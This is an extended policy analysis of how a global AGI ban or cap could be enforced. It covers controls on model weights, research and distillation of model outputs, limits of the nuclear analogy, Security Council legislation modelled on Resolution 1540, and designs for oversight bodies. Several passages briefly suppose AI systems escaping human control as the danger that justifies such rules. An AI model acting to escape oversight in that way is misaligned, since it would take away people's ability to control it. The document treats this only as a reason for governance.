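The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones. Scher and colleagues' figure of six months is a rough guide to the gap, although it dates from 2025 and compares countries rather than open and closed models. If it still holds, perfect security at the closed companies would keep a new capability from a terrorist group for only about six months, after which the group could download a similar model. Non-proliferation therefore needs a rule on publishing models as well as one on theft, and the publishing rule would affect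 Chinese companies most. A training cap would help, because developers of open models could no longer catch up by training larger ones.

### Algorithms and know-how

MIRI worded its research ban broadly because companies can divide their work between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three states would be responsible for stopping the work. Each party would also set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

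The United States already has some laws that could help limit the spread. Under its "deemed export" rule, an American company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign citizen, even inside the United States. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions. These laws work better for a specific design or document than for general skill, which people take with them when they change jobs.

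Researchers who travel or move abroad can also spread methods. Hendrycks and colleagues describe officials in an adversarial country pressuring a visiting researcher from an American company to reveal secrets before leaving. They say Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. Dismissing them all would send much of their expertise abroad at once.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and many of them could presumably learn the skills they lack for that work. Governments could also pay specialists to work on other things. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs to give them less reason to work for other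 governments. This would probably cost much more for AI researchers, because private companies compete to hire them.

### Copying a model through its outputs

To distil a strong model, a developer needs only its answers to many questions, not its weights. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (Reuters, 2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays once for an expensive answer and can reuse it many times.

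A compute cap would hardly affect this. If each of the 10,750 examples contained 1,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 72-billion-parameter model would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, or roughly five minutes on sixteen H100s at full speed. Even ten billion tokens of answers would take only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. Such a small run adds selected skills to an existing model. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, as Reuters points out, and it does not remove the need for computing power.

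A treaty would therefore have to regulate the company that supplies the answers. States could require AI companies to identify their customers and check for anyone extracting answers in bulk. They could also forbid developers to train on the outputs of models above the cap. The main barriers now are contracts and regional blocks. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, but distillation itself is not illegal.

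Chinese companies have evaded these barriers on a large scale, according to a joint advisory on distillation issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They said the companies got around regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a supplier cut off one route, software switched to another. The agencies advised American companies to look for accounts with unusually heavy use, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected.

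The advisory is less reliable on details. It says DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. This error does not refute the general charge, which fits the Chinese papers that Reuters found. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes how military researchers have also used the method, training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

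China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Chinese officials had been slightly more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

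It is also unclear how much a crackdown would achieve. The US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered as well. If they are right, Chinese developers would continue to make much of their progress without answers from American models. A treaty would also need a different justification from the one the two governments discussed in Chengdu, which was to protect American companies from theft by Chinese ones. A rule based on safety would have to stop American companies from distilling their own most dangerous models.

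### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Fissile material is scarce, and nobody can copy it. If eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, go missing from a plant, careful accounting should reveal the loss. States could not account for model weights this way, however thorough their inspections, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. A connection of ten gigabits a second can carry a one-terabyte model out of a building in about thirteen minutes.

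Supporters of controls often compare AI chips to uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat chips like enriched uranium, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. Frontier chips come from very few suppliers, and few nuclear materials have ever had such a narrow supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

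This reply holds for now, at least for large training runs. A hidden stockpile of chips also loses its value within years, unlike one of uranium. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics. China is also building its own chip supply chain. And Taiwan is not a UN member, so a treaty or a Council resolution could not bind it in the ordinary way. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement between Taiwan, the IAEA and the United States under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections.

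Private companies build most frontier AI, so governments would have to pass laws to make them comply with a treaty, whereas states own their nuclear weapons programmes and can give the laboratories orders. In this respect the Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent than the NPT. After ratifying it, the United States passed a law in 1998 to apply its rules to the private chemical industry. State ownership did not stop nuclear technology from spreading, however. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

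The difference in commercial value is harder to answer. Nuclear weapons earn no money, so a government that gives them up loses no industry. Nuclear power does earn money, but inspectors can distinguish it from a weapons programme by checking how far a state has enriched its uranium. With AI, the models that companies sell may also have the capabilities that people fear. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation because it would make AI cheaper for Chinese factories. MIRI's draft offers states a version of the NPT's bargain, in which members may keep using chips and existing models under supervision while outsiders lose access to new chips. Members would still have to give up the income from better models, and that loss would grow as AI became more valuable.

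In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether and classes AGI as an information technology, like the internet and automation. Arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that other states can see, and governments have a poor record of controlling technologies without such visible signs. Governments have agreed only non-binding limits on cyberattacks and none on industrial automation. Her argument applies well to weights, methods and outputs, but less well to chips, which are physical objects. During the Cold War, Western states jointly restricted semiconductor exports to the Communist bloc through a committee known as CoCom. But CoCom was an embargo by one side against the other, much like today's American chip controls, while an AGI treaty would need the United States and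 China to run the controls together.

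## A treaty or a binding Council resolution

A treaty or a Chapter VII resolution would have to make rules on chips, model weights and methods legally binding in every country where a developer might set up.

The Council cannot make a state join a treaty, but it can order the state to do what the treaty requires. It tried this with North Korea in 2006, three years after North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. In Resolution 1718 the Council demanded that North Korea return to the treaty and ordered it to act in line with the obligations of a party, but North Korea did neither.

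### What the Charter allows

Article 24 of the UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security. The Council acts on members' behalf and must respect the UN's purposes and principles. Under Article 25, members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Lawyers disagree about what the last phrase means, as Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*. It may mean that states must obey only decisions within the Council's powers. Some lawyers reject this reading because each state could then judge for itself which decisions to obey.

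Under Article 39, which opens Chapter VII, the Council first determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", and then recommends or decides how to respond. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as economic sanctions, and its list of examples is not exhaustive. If those measures would be inadequate, Article 42 allows the Council to use force.

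Under Article 103, a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. For example, if the Council banned exports of AI chips to a country, a supplier state could not lawfully sell them there even if a trade agreement required it to.

States have to comply where a Council resolution "decides" something, but where it "calls upon" them to act, it is only a recommendation. A Chapter VII resolution permits force only if the Council explicitly authorises it, often by allowing states to use "all necessary means", according to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They add that it is disputed whether any court can review the Council's decisions. Unless the International Court of Justice agreed to hear such a case, states would apparently have to treat every resolution as valid.

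### The first general law: Resolution 1373

For most of its history, the Council used Chapter VII against particular states or in particular conflicts. In the 1990s it set up war crimes tribunals and drew borders, but *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) argues that it always tied these measures to a specific conflict.

This changed on 28 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington. In Resolution 1373, the Council ordered all states to suppress the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists safe haven, among other duties (Stromseth, *The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Role*). Several clauses were almost identical to those of a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that had not yet entered into force (Talmon, *The Security Council as World Legislature*, 2005). The Council had thus bound every UN member to rules from that convention, including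 states that had never signed it. It could do the same with an AGI treaty that was awaiting ratification.

Costa Rica's representative said that the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time in history. According to Talmon, none of the thirty-seven states that spoke in a debate on terrorism the following January objected to the Council making law. The shock of the attacks probably explains much of this acceptance. An AI disaster might produce similar agreement, but supporters of an AGI ban want it in place before any disaster happens.

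### Resolution 1540

The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons deal mainly with states. Before 2004 they did little to stop terrorists from acquiring such weapons, or private suppliers like Khan's network from selling the technology. Amending the treaties could have taken years. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to require every state to criminalise proliferation, adopt strict export controls and secure its sensitive materials.

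American and British diplomats discussed the early drafts first, then brought in China, France and Russia. They presented the text to the ten elected members only after the five permanent members had agreed on it. China and others got a clause on intercepting ships removed. Six countries outside the Council, including Canada, South Africa and Switzerland, asked for an open debate, and on 22 April 2004 more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. The debate changed little in the text, but the sponsors agreed to extend the monitoring committee's term from six months to two years.

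All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution on 28 April, seven months after Bush's speech. They included Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons outside the NPT and had raised some of the strongest objections. Pakistan's representative told the Council that Pakistan shared the resolution's central objective and appreciated the sponsors' efforts to address its concerns.

The resolution opens by affirming that the proliferation of these weapons is a threat to international peace and security, which gave the Council its basis for using Chapter VII. It has three main duties:

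1. States must not support any non-state actor that tries to develop, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things or to help others do them.
3. They must control the weapons and related materials at home, by keeping accounts of them, guarding them, policing borders and regulating exports.

The duty to control materials also covers industry and the state's own facilities. The resolution leaves states' rights and obligations under the three weapons treaties unchanged, so it does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to give up anything.

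The Council also set up a committee of all its members, which works by consensus and relies largely on states' own reports. The committee had no more than eight experts at a time in its first years. The resolution contains no penalties, and the British representative assured other states that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

States were slow to comply. Ahlström reports that 59 of the 191 members met the deadline for a first report in October 2004. By April 2006, two years after the vote, 129 had reported. Most of the 62 that had not were developing countries, many of them in Africa or the Pacific, and the states that had reported accounted for the overwhelming majority of trade in the relevant goods. Of the 129, 80 had some export controls on these goods and 69 had penalties for breaking them. Only 38 countries controlled "intangible" transfers, where technology crosses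 a border without any physical goods. Nearly every state has since submitted a report, though the reports contain only what governments choose to tell the committee about their laws. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

The same pattern would be less worrying for AGI at first, because few countries have the data centres to train a large model, but it would become more worrying if developers could move their chips to a country that had not yet passed the required laws. Weak control of intangible transfers would matter from the start, because companies can send model weights and training methods over the internet.

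### The dispute over the Council as legislator

Talmon counts a resolution as legislation if it creates general duties that apply to an indefinite number of cases, usually without a time limit. Under this definition, the Council was legislating when it ordered states to freeze the assets of anyone who commits terrorist acts, but not when it ordered them to freeze those of a particular group, Osama bin Laden and his associates. Talmon finds four examples: Resolutions 1373 and 1540, and two resolutions from 2002 and 2003 that shielded some UN peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst count only Resolutions 1373 and 1540.

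The states whose April 2004 speeches are recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2004) mostly agreed on the danger of proliferation, but not on the Council's right to make law about it. Pakistan said that five nuclear-armed states with vetoes were not the right body to oversee non-proliferation. India objected that the Council would both define the rules and monitor them, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" Indonesia argued that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily, and that global legislation by the Council was inconsistent with the Charter.

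The sponsors replied that the matter was urgent. The United Kingdom said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but warned that negotiating one could take years.

Many other states accepted the resolution as an exception. Algeria said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but supported action because the threat was urgent and no binding rules existed. Switzerland would accept such a role only in exceptional circumstances and wanted a review after a certain time. New Zealand called the resolution "a critical stopgap measure" and urged states to start work on a treaty. Governments that reason this way might accept a resolution on AGI, because no treaty prohibits AGI. They would first have to believe that the danger was urgent, which was much easier to show for terrorism after 2001.

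Legal scholars were also divided. In *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002), Paul Szasz said Resolution 1373 broke new ground because the Council had given orders to all states without trying to discipline a particular one. José Alvarez objected that the Council was bypassing the multilateral treaty, the usual way for states to make law together. In *The Ultra Vires Character of Legislative Action by the Security Council*, Elberling (2005) called such legislation ultra vires, or beyond the Council's legal powers.

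Ahlström disagrees, at least about Resolution 1540. He sees the Council's earlier practice of acting only on specific situations as a habit, not a requirement of Article 39's wording. The critics have a stronger argument about weapons. Other parts of the Charter give the Council and the General Assembly only an advisory role on how many and what kind of arms states may hold, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that states are bound only by the limits on armaments they have accepted. Some lawyers conclude that the Council may disarm a particular country, as it did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but may not regulate arms for all states.

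This objection applies more strongly the more supporters of an AGI ban present AGI as a weapon. If they instead present it as a dangerous civilian technology, they avoid the objection but can draw less support from Resolution 1540.

No court is likely to settle the matter soon, so the outcome depends largely on what states do. *The Security Council as World Legislator*, a 2006 panel report from IILJ, an institute at New York University, notes that states can ignore the Council if it stretches its powers too far. Ahlström likewise treats implementation as the main sign of whether states have accepted a disputed resolution. By that test Resolution 1540 has done fairly well, but most governments already favoured what it required, whereas a ban on AGI would require some of them to give up an industry.

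### Could AGI be a threat to the peace?

Article 39 gives the Council wide discretion to decide what counts as a threat to the peace. It does not have to wait for an attack or identify an enemy. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although it did not invoke Chapter VII. By the same reasoning, it could find that an AI system that escaped human control was such a threat.

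Resolution 1540 also shows that the Council can act on a general danger before it has led to a catastrophe. According to Ahlström, the logic behind the resolution is that the more states have weapons of mass destruction, the greater the risk that someone will use them. The argument for banning AGI is similar, since each additional developer adds to the chance that one of them loses control of it. This argument may be stronger, because a developer could cause the harm by accident.

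In 2004, Pakistan made the best case against this kind of finding. It argued that the danger of non-state actors spreading these weapons might be real but was not imminent, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. The sponsors could point to a religious sect's release of sarin on the Tokyo metro in 1995, al-Qaeda's experiments with chemicals and toxins, and the Khan network's sales of nuclear technology. The Council had also called the proliferation of these weapons a threat as early as 1992.

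Supporters of an AGI resolution would have less evidence to cite, and would rely mainly on forecasts, laboratory tests and the warnings of people who build AI. Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and governments that hope AI will make them richer have a reason to side with the optimists. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons exist to cause harm, whereas most people use AI for ordinary work.

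If the Council found that AGI development was a threat to the peace, the finding would probably stand, because the Council has discretion in the matter and no court regularly reviews its decisions. The greater difficulty would be political, since the governments of the United States and China would have to agree that some of their own most valuable companies were creating the threat.

The Council might more easily agree on a narrower finding, that AI systems able to help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction are a threat to the peace. This would follow closely from Resolution 1540. It would support controls to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, but not a ban on AGI for everyone.

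### A resolution modelled on 1540

Resolution 1540 cannot simply be applied to AGI, because it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening it to cover the effect of AI on these weapons. The present text appears to cover dual-use technology (technology with both peaceful and harmful uses), though Punzi argues that it seems to leave this out. Its definition of "related materials" includes listed equipment and technology that could help someone make these weapons, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read that definition as covering dual-use goods.

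An AI chip on a national control list might therefore already count as a related material if it could help someone design a nuclear weapon. States would then have to control it, but training AGI with it would remain legal. Changing this would require a new Council resolution, which could follow the structure of Resolution 1540.

In the preamble, the Council would affirm that the development of AGI is a threat to international peace and security, and state that it was acting under Chapter VII. Diplomats might propose "uncontrolled AGI" to win more votes, but that wording would let every government claim that its own project was under control.

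Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" by reference to existing treaties and control lists. No treaty list exists for AGI, so the Council would have to attach its own, perhaps starting with MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP on training.

It would also have to change the definition of a non-state actor. The leading AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, are companies, which are non-state actors in the everyday sense. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which includes a company that handles chemical weapons without permission but not one authorised by its government. If the Council copied this definition, the United States could license OpenAI to build AGI, China could license DeepSeek, and neither company would be covered. A ban would have to apply to any person or organisation, with or without a licence.

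Paragraph 1 would bar states from giving any form of support to anyone trying to build AGI. This would rule out grants and government contracts for that purpose, and probably cheap land or electricity for a data centre that a government knew would be used for prohibited training.

The Council would then need to add a clause forbidding states to build AGI themselves, which has no equivalent in Resolution 1540. Without it, the American and Chinese armed forces could continue the work their companies had to stop. This would be the hardest clause to pass, because the permanent members would be restricting their own programmes.

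Paragraph 2 would require each state to pass laws that prohibit training above the cap and punish violations. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" laws without defining either term, and a numerical cap would be clearer. Brazil argued in 2004 that such a clause should respect the independence of national legislatures. That independence would be an acute problem in the United States, where the president's ambassador could vote for the resolution and Congress could then refuse to pass the law, leaving the country in breach of a rule it had supported.

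Paragraph 3, on domestic controls, would require states to keep registers of advanced chips, protect data centres and model weights, police smuggling, and license exports. The controls would also have to cover remote access to chips and the transfer of weights or methods over the internet. South Africa warned in 2004 that without clear lists of controlled items, states would interpret their duties differently. Chips change quickly, so someone would have to keep an AI list up to date.

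Paragraph 4 of the resolution would create a committee of all fifteen Council members, and states would report to it within six months. If it worked by consensus like the 1540 committee, any member could block a critical finding, even an elected member with no veto in the Council. Self-reporting would also be far too weak for a ban that states have strong reasons to break, so the Council would need to require inspections.

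Following paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540 (2004), the Council could provide that nothing in an AGI resolution would conflict with a later AGI treaty. It could also invite richer states to help poorer ones draft laws and train customs officers, as it did in paragraph 7. In paragraph 10, the Council called on states to cooperate against trafficking within existing international law, so copying that paragraph would give no state a new right to board a ship carrying smuggled chips. Finally, the Council would promise to monitor the resolution and take "further decisions" if necessary, but punishing a violator would take another vote, as it does under Resolution 1540.

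### Comparing the two routes

| | Treaty | Chapter VII resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually years | Seventeen days after the attacks for 1373, seven months after Bush's request for 1540 |
| Consent | Binds states that ratify | Binds every UN member, after nine votes and no veto |
| Detail | Can include long technical rules and an inspectorate | General duties so far, with methods left to states |
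| Duration | As the parties agree | Until the Council ends it, unless the text sets a date |
| Withdrawal | Often allowed, after three months' notice under the NPT | No separate right to withdraw |

The difference in speed matters because a fixed compute cap allows more capable systems as algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's tenfold yearly rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fourfold in the seven months it took to pass Resolution 1540. It would fall nearly fiftyfold in the twenty months the NPT took only to go from first signatures to entry into force. A resolution would still leave some delay, because governments would have to pass laws and hire inspectors.

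A treaty is better suited to detailed rules. New Zealand said in 2004 that it was very hard to set up a comprehensive verification framework under a Council resolution. The Council did impose a disarmament regime on Iraq, but Iraq was a single, defeated country. For AGI, the Council would have to agree on inspections inside the United States and China. Treaty negotiators could work out the details over months and give each side something in return, such as continued access to chips.

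The veto makes a resolution difficult to pass, and equally difficult to repeal if it has no end date. Any permanent member could keep a ban on AGI in force by vetoing its repeal, even if researchers had found a safe way to build AGI. Council legislation can last in practice. The Institute for Advanced Study's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law* describes the body of law that began with Resolution 1373 as becoming ever more entrenched more than a decade later. A permanent member could also stop the Council from tightening the ban by vetoing a lower compute cap, as the United States or China could under MIRI's draft.

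The strongest legal argument for a resolution is probably that states cannot withdraw from it. A state could leave a treaty just as it came close to building AGI, much as North Korea did with the NPT. However, the North Korean case also shows that a determined government may ignore a Council resolution.

### A treaty that the Council endorses

Governments could combine the two routes by negotiating a treaty and asking the Council to support it. The weakest form of support would be a recommendation. In Resolution 1540 the Council already calls on states to promote universal membership of the main weapons treaties, and it could do the same for an AGI treaty.

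The Council could go further and make the treaty's central prohibitions binding on states that had not joined, much as it did in Resolution 1373. Holdouts would not become parties or gain a vote in the treaty's institutions, but they could no longer offer developers a safe haven. Some would resent this. India told the Council in 2004 that non-proliferation treaties should be "multilaterally negotiated, not imposed", and that it would accept no obligations from treaties it had not signed. An open negotiation would meet part of that objection if it offered holdouts a real say.

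The Council could also act first, with a short resolution freezing the largest training runs for a year or two while governments negotiated a treaty. Algeria, Switzerland and New Zealand wanted a treaty to follow Resolution 1540 in a similar way. States adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism in 2005, but no treaty has replaced the whole resolution, which is still in force after twenty-two years. An expiry date would put more pressure on the negotiators, but the freeze might end before they had finished.

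A Council resolution could also make it harder to leave the treaty. If the Council had separately imposed the same prohibitions, a state that withdrew would still have to obey them. Even the United States and China would be bound, because they could veto new sanctions against themselves but could not cancel the existing duties without the agreement of the other permanent members. Both would have to accept this limit in advance, since either could veto the original resolution.

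## The bodies that would run the regime

Once a treaty or Council resolution was in force, someone would have to set the compute thresholds and keep revising them, license exceptions such as a large training run for a medical model, inspect data centres, judge whether a state had broken the rules, and punish it if it had. Someone would also have to decide when the ban could end. The Security Council could do all of this work or only a small part of it, and the regime could still be called "Council-led".

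### How the nuclear regime divides the work

In the nuclear regime, the Council's main job is punishment. The IAEA's staff carry out the inspections, and its Board of Governors judges what they find and reports violators to the Council. The Board has 35 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen are countries with advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference, which includes every IAEA member, elects the other 22 for two-year terms and tries to balance the regions.

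No country has a veto on the Board, so a permanent member of the Security Council cannot stop the Board from finding that an ally cheated, though it can still stop the Council from punishing that ally. Other governments can use the finding to justify sanctions of their own. If the Security Council judged compliance itself, a permanent member could block the finding too.

The nuclear regime is a less useful model for the other jobs. The NPT bans most of its members from having any nuclear explosive, so nobody has to revise a threshold every year, license exceptions to it, or decide when nuclear weapons have become safe to own. An agency for AGI would need the power to make such decisions, which the IAEA has never had.

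### Lessons from other security agreements

Wasil and colleagues also studied agreements on chemical weapons, biological weapons, American and Russian missiles, and exports of military technology. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has an executive council of 41 states, which takes most decisions by a two-thirds majority. When one member state asks for an inspection of a suspicious site in another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council (31 states) vote to stop it within 12 hours.

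The START treaties relied on a joint commission in which Washington and Moscow had to agree on everything. This kept the number of negotiators small but exposed the treaties to disputes over other issues. Russia stopped inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI treaty run by the United States and China could break down in the same way over Taiwan.

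If a body needs consensus among many states, a single state can block its decisions. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, must all agree before they change its lists of controlled goods. Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. The same rule would cause more trouble in an AI treaty, because lists of AI chips would need updating far more often than lists of tanks.

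The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and a support staff of three. The Soviet Union joined it and then employed more than 50,000 people in a secret weapons programme. Other governments learned about the programme from defectors.

Wasil and colleagues add that an AI agency would need staff who understood the latest methods, and such people might not want to work for an organisation that only policed others. This is one reason to let the agency do research as well, although doing so could compromise its judgement later.

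### Four designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, leaves most of the jobs to an agency that its parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith to create. The nuclear powers made a similar promise about disarmament in the NPT, and more than half a century later they still have nuclear weapons. The NPT could rely on an existing inspectorate, the IAEA, which was already 13 years old when the treaty entered into force. Under the 2023 draft, states would at first have to declare their own large stocks of chips and police their own developers.

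They would also report to the Security Council anyone they suspected of building highly dangerous AI. The Council would hear about suspected breaches earlier than it does in the nuclear regime, because no board would examine the evidence first. But the draft contains no instructions for what the Council should do next. The Council might receive many accusations from rival governments and have no trusted inspectors to check them.

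Scher and colleagues' draft places a governing council above a technical agency. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China. Each can veto changes to the rules, and both must agree before the council appoints the agency's head, adopts a budget or sends inspectors to a suspicious site. They also have a direct say in licensing, so a French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre.

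Other parties could recommend amendments, but the governing council could ignore them, and any amendment it approved would take effect without a wider vote. The council would resemble a Security Council with two permanent members and no elected ones. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that rules are easier to change quickly when few states have to approve, but they leave room for more members. France, Russia and the United Kingdom would probably demand seats, since they would lack the veto they have at the UN.

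A more serious problem is that the governing council would also judge its own members. It would act by consensus, so the United States could block a finding that it had cheated, or an inspection of an American site. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own verification and see everything the technical agency collects. But if one caught the other cheating, it might have to respond without a formal ruling. The fifteen-seat council proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would decide by majority vote, so it would be better at judging its most powerful members, if they could be persuaded to join.

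The Millennium Project's plan goes through the General Assembly. Jerome Glenn, the project's chief executive, chaired an expert panel for the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The members included Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). In May 2025 the panel called for an Assembly session on AGI. The session would consider an observatory to give early warnings, a system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency.

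In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, Glenn proposes that national governments license AGI and the UN coordinate them. The convention would sort AI into tiers of risk, with licences for some systems, joint research facilities for more dangerous ones, and "red lines" that nobody could cross. The plan would regulate AGI, so there would be no general ban to enforce or lift. Glenn supports an agency like the IAEA but expects its work to be harder because uranium, unlike AGI, "cannot re-write its own atomic code".

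The plan draws on a study in which 55 experts answered questions about AGI and an international panel of 299 people rated possible rules and institutions. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* reports that the panel gave its highest rating to a system in which people and AI govern together. People who fear losing control of AI are unlikely to want it to help run the safeguards.

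None of the four items gives the Security Council a task. Glenn complained in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that three Council sessions on AI had failed to address AGI, although speakers at the 2023 meeting did raise the loss of control. The General Assembly is a natural place to launch a convention because every state has a vote and none has a veto, but its resolutions cannot force states to join one. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Glenn was still suggesting that member states request the special session.

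A joint international project would give one organisation the sole right to build advanced AI. Supporters often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a version called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, with a moratorium for everyone else. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that a single project appeals because, with no rivals to overtake it, it could slow down and spend more on safety. In the earlier illustration, replacing five racing developers with one would cut the combined risk from about 23 per cent to 5 per cent, and a careful project might lower it further.

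Finke also recognizes that governments might never create the project, because it would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation and, if it succeeded, could become more powerful than the states that founded it. Scher and colleagues make the more basic objection that even if the race ended, no company, regulator or international body would know how to control superintelligence. They would accept a global project only later, as one of the conditions for lifting their proposed ban.

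| Job | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Scher and colleagues | Glenn | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | Yearly conference, later an agency | Technical agency, with US and Chinese vetoes | Framework convention | Member states |
| License exceptions | No exceptions above the cap | Technical agency, with US and Chinese vetoes | National governments | The project is the only exception |
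| Inspect | States at first, later an agency | Technical agency, United States and China | Undecided | Undecided |
| Judge compliance | Undecided | United States and China, by consensus | Undecided | Undecided |
| Punish | Undecided | Governing council recommends, states act | Undecided | Undecided |
| End the ban | The agency | United States and China, by consensus | No general ban | Member states |
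| Role of the Security Council | Receives reports of suspects | Hears appeals before states use force | None | None in Finke's account |

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states should normally try several steps, including an appeal to the Security Council, before resorting to sabotage or military action, but they may skip the appeal in an emergency. Wasil and colleagues point to a reason for keeping the Council's role small. Agencies that depend on it for enforcement may get none, as when Russia's vetoes protected Syria after inspectors found that it had used chemical weapons.

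Supporters of a Council-led regime could still use parts of these designs. The Council can create its own technical bodies, as it did in 1991 with a commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons. A similar body could set thresholds and carry out inspections, while a separate board without vetoes judged compliance. The Council would then deal only with punishment. This would closely follow the nuclear model, and an official finding of a violation would stand even if a veto blocked any penalty.

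### The UN's existing AI bodies

The UN began to build institutions for AI on the advice of its High-Level Advisory Body, a group of experts appointed by Secretary-General Guterres. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an AI office in the UN Secretariat, among other things. The Advisory Body also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet. It said states might need a stronger institution to monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

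In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a yearly forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel reviews evidence and publishes reports but has no authority to inspect laboratories or tell states what to do.

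The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. According to the sustainable-development institute IISD, the report warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in AI's capabilities. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, who told UN News (2026) that no country could deal with AI alone. She said the UN could provide a common solution, but asked whether its member states would act.

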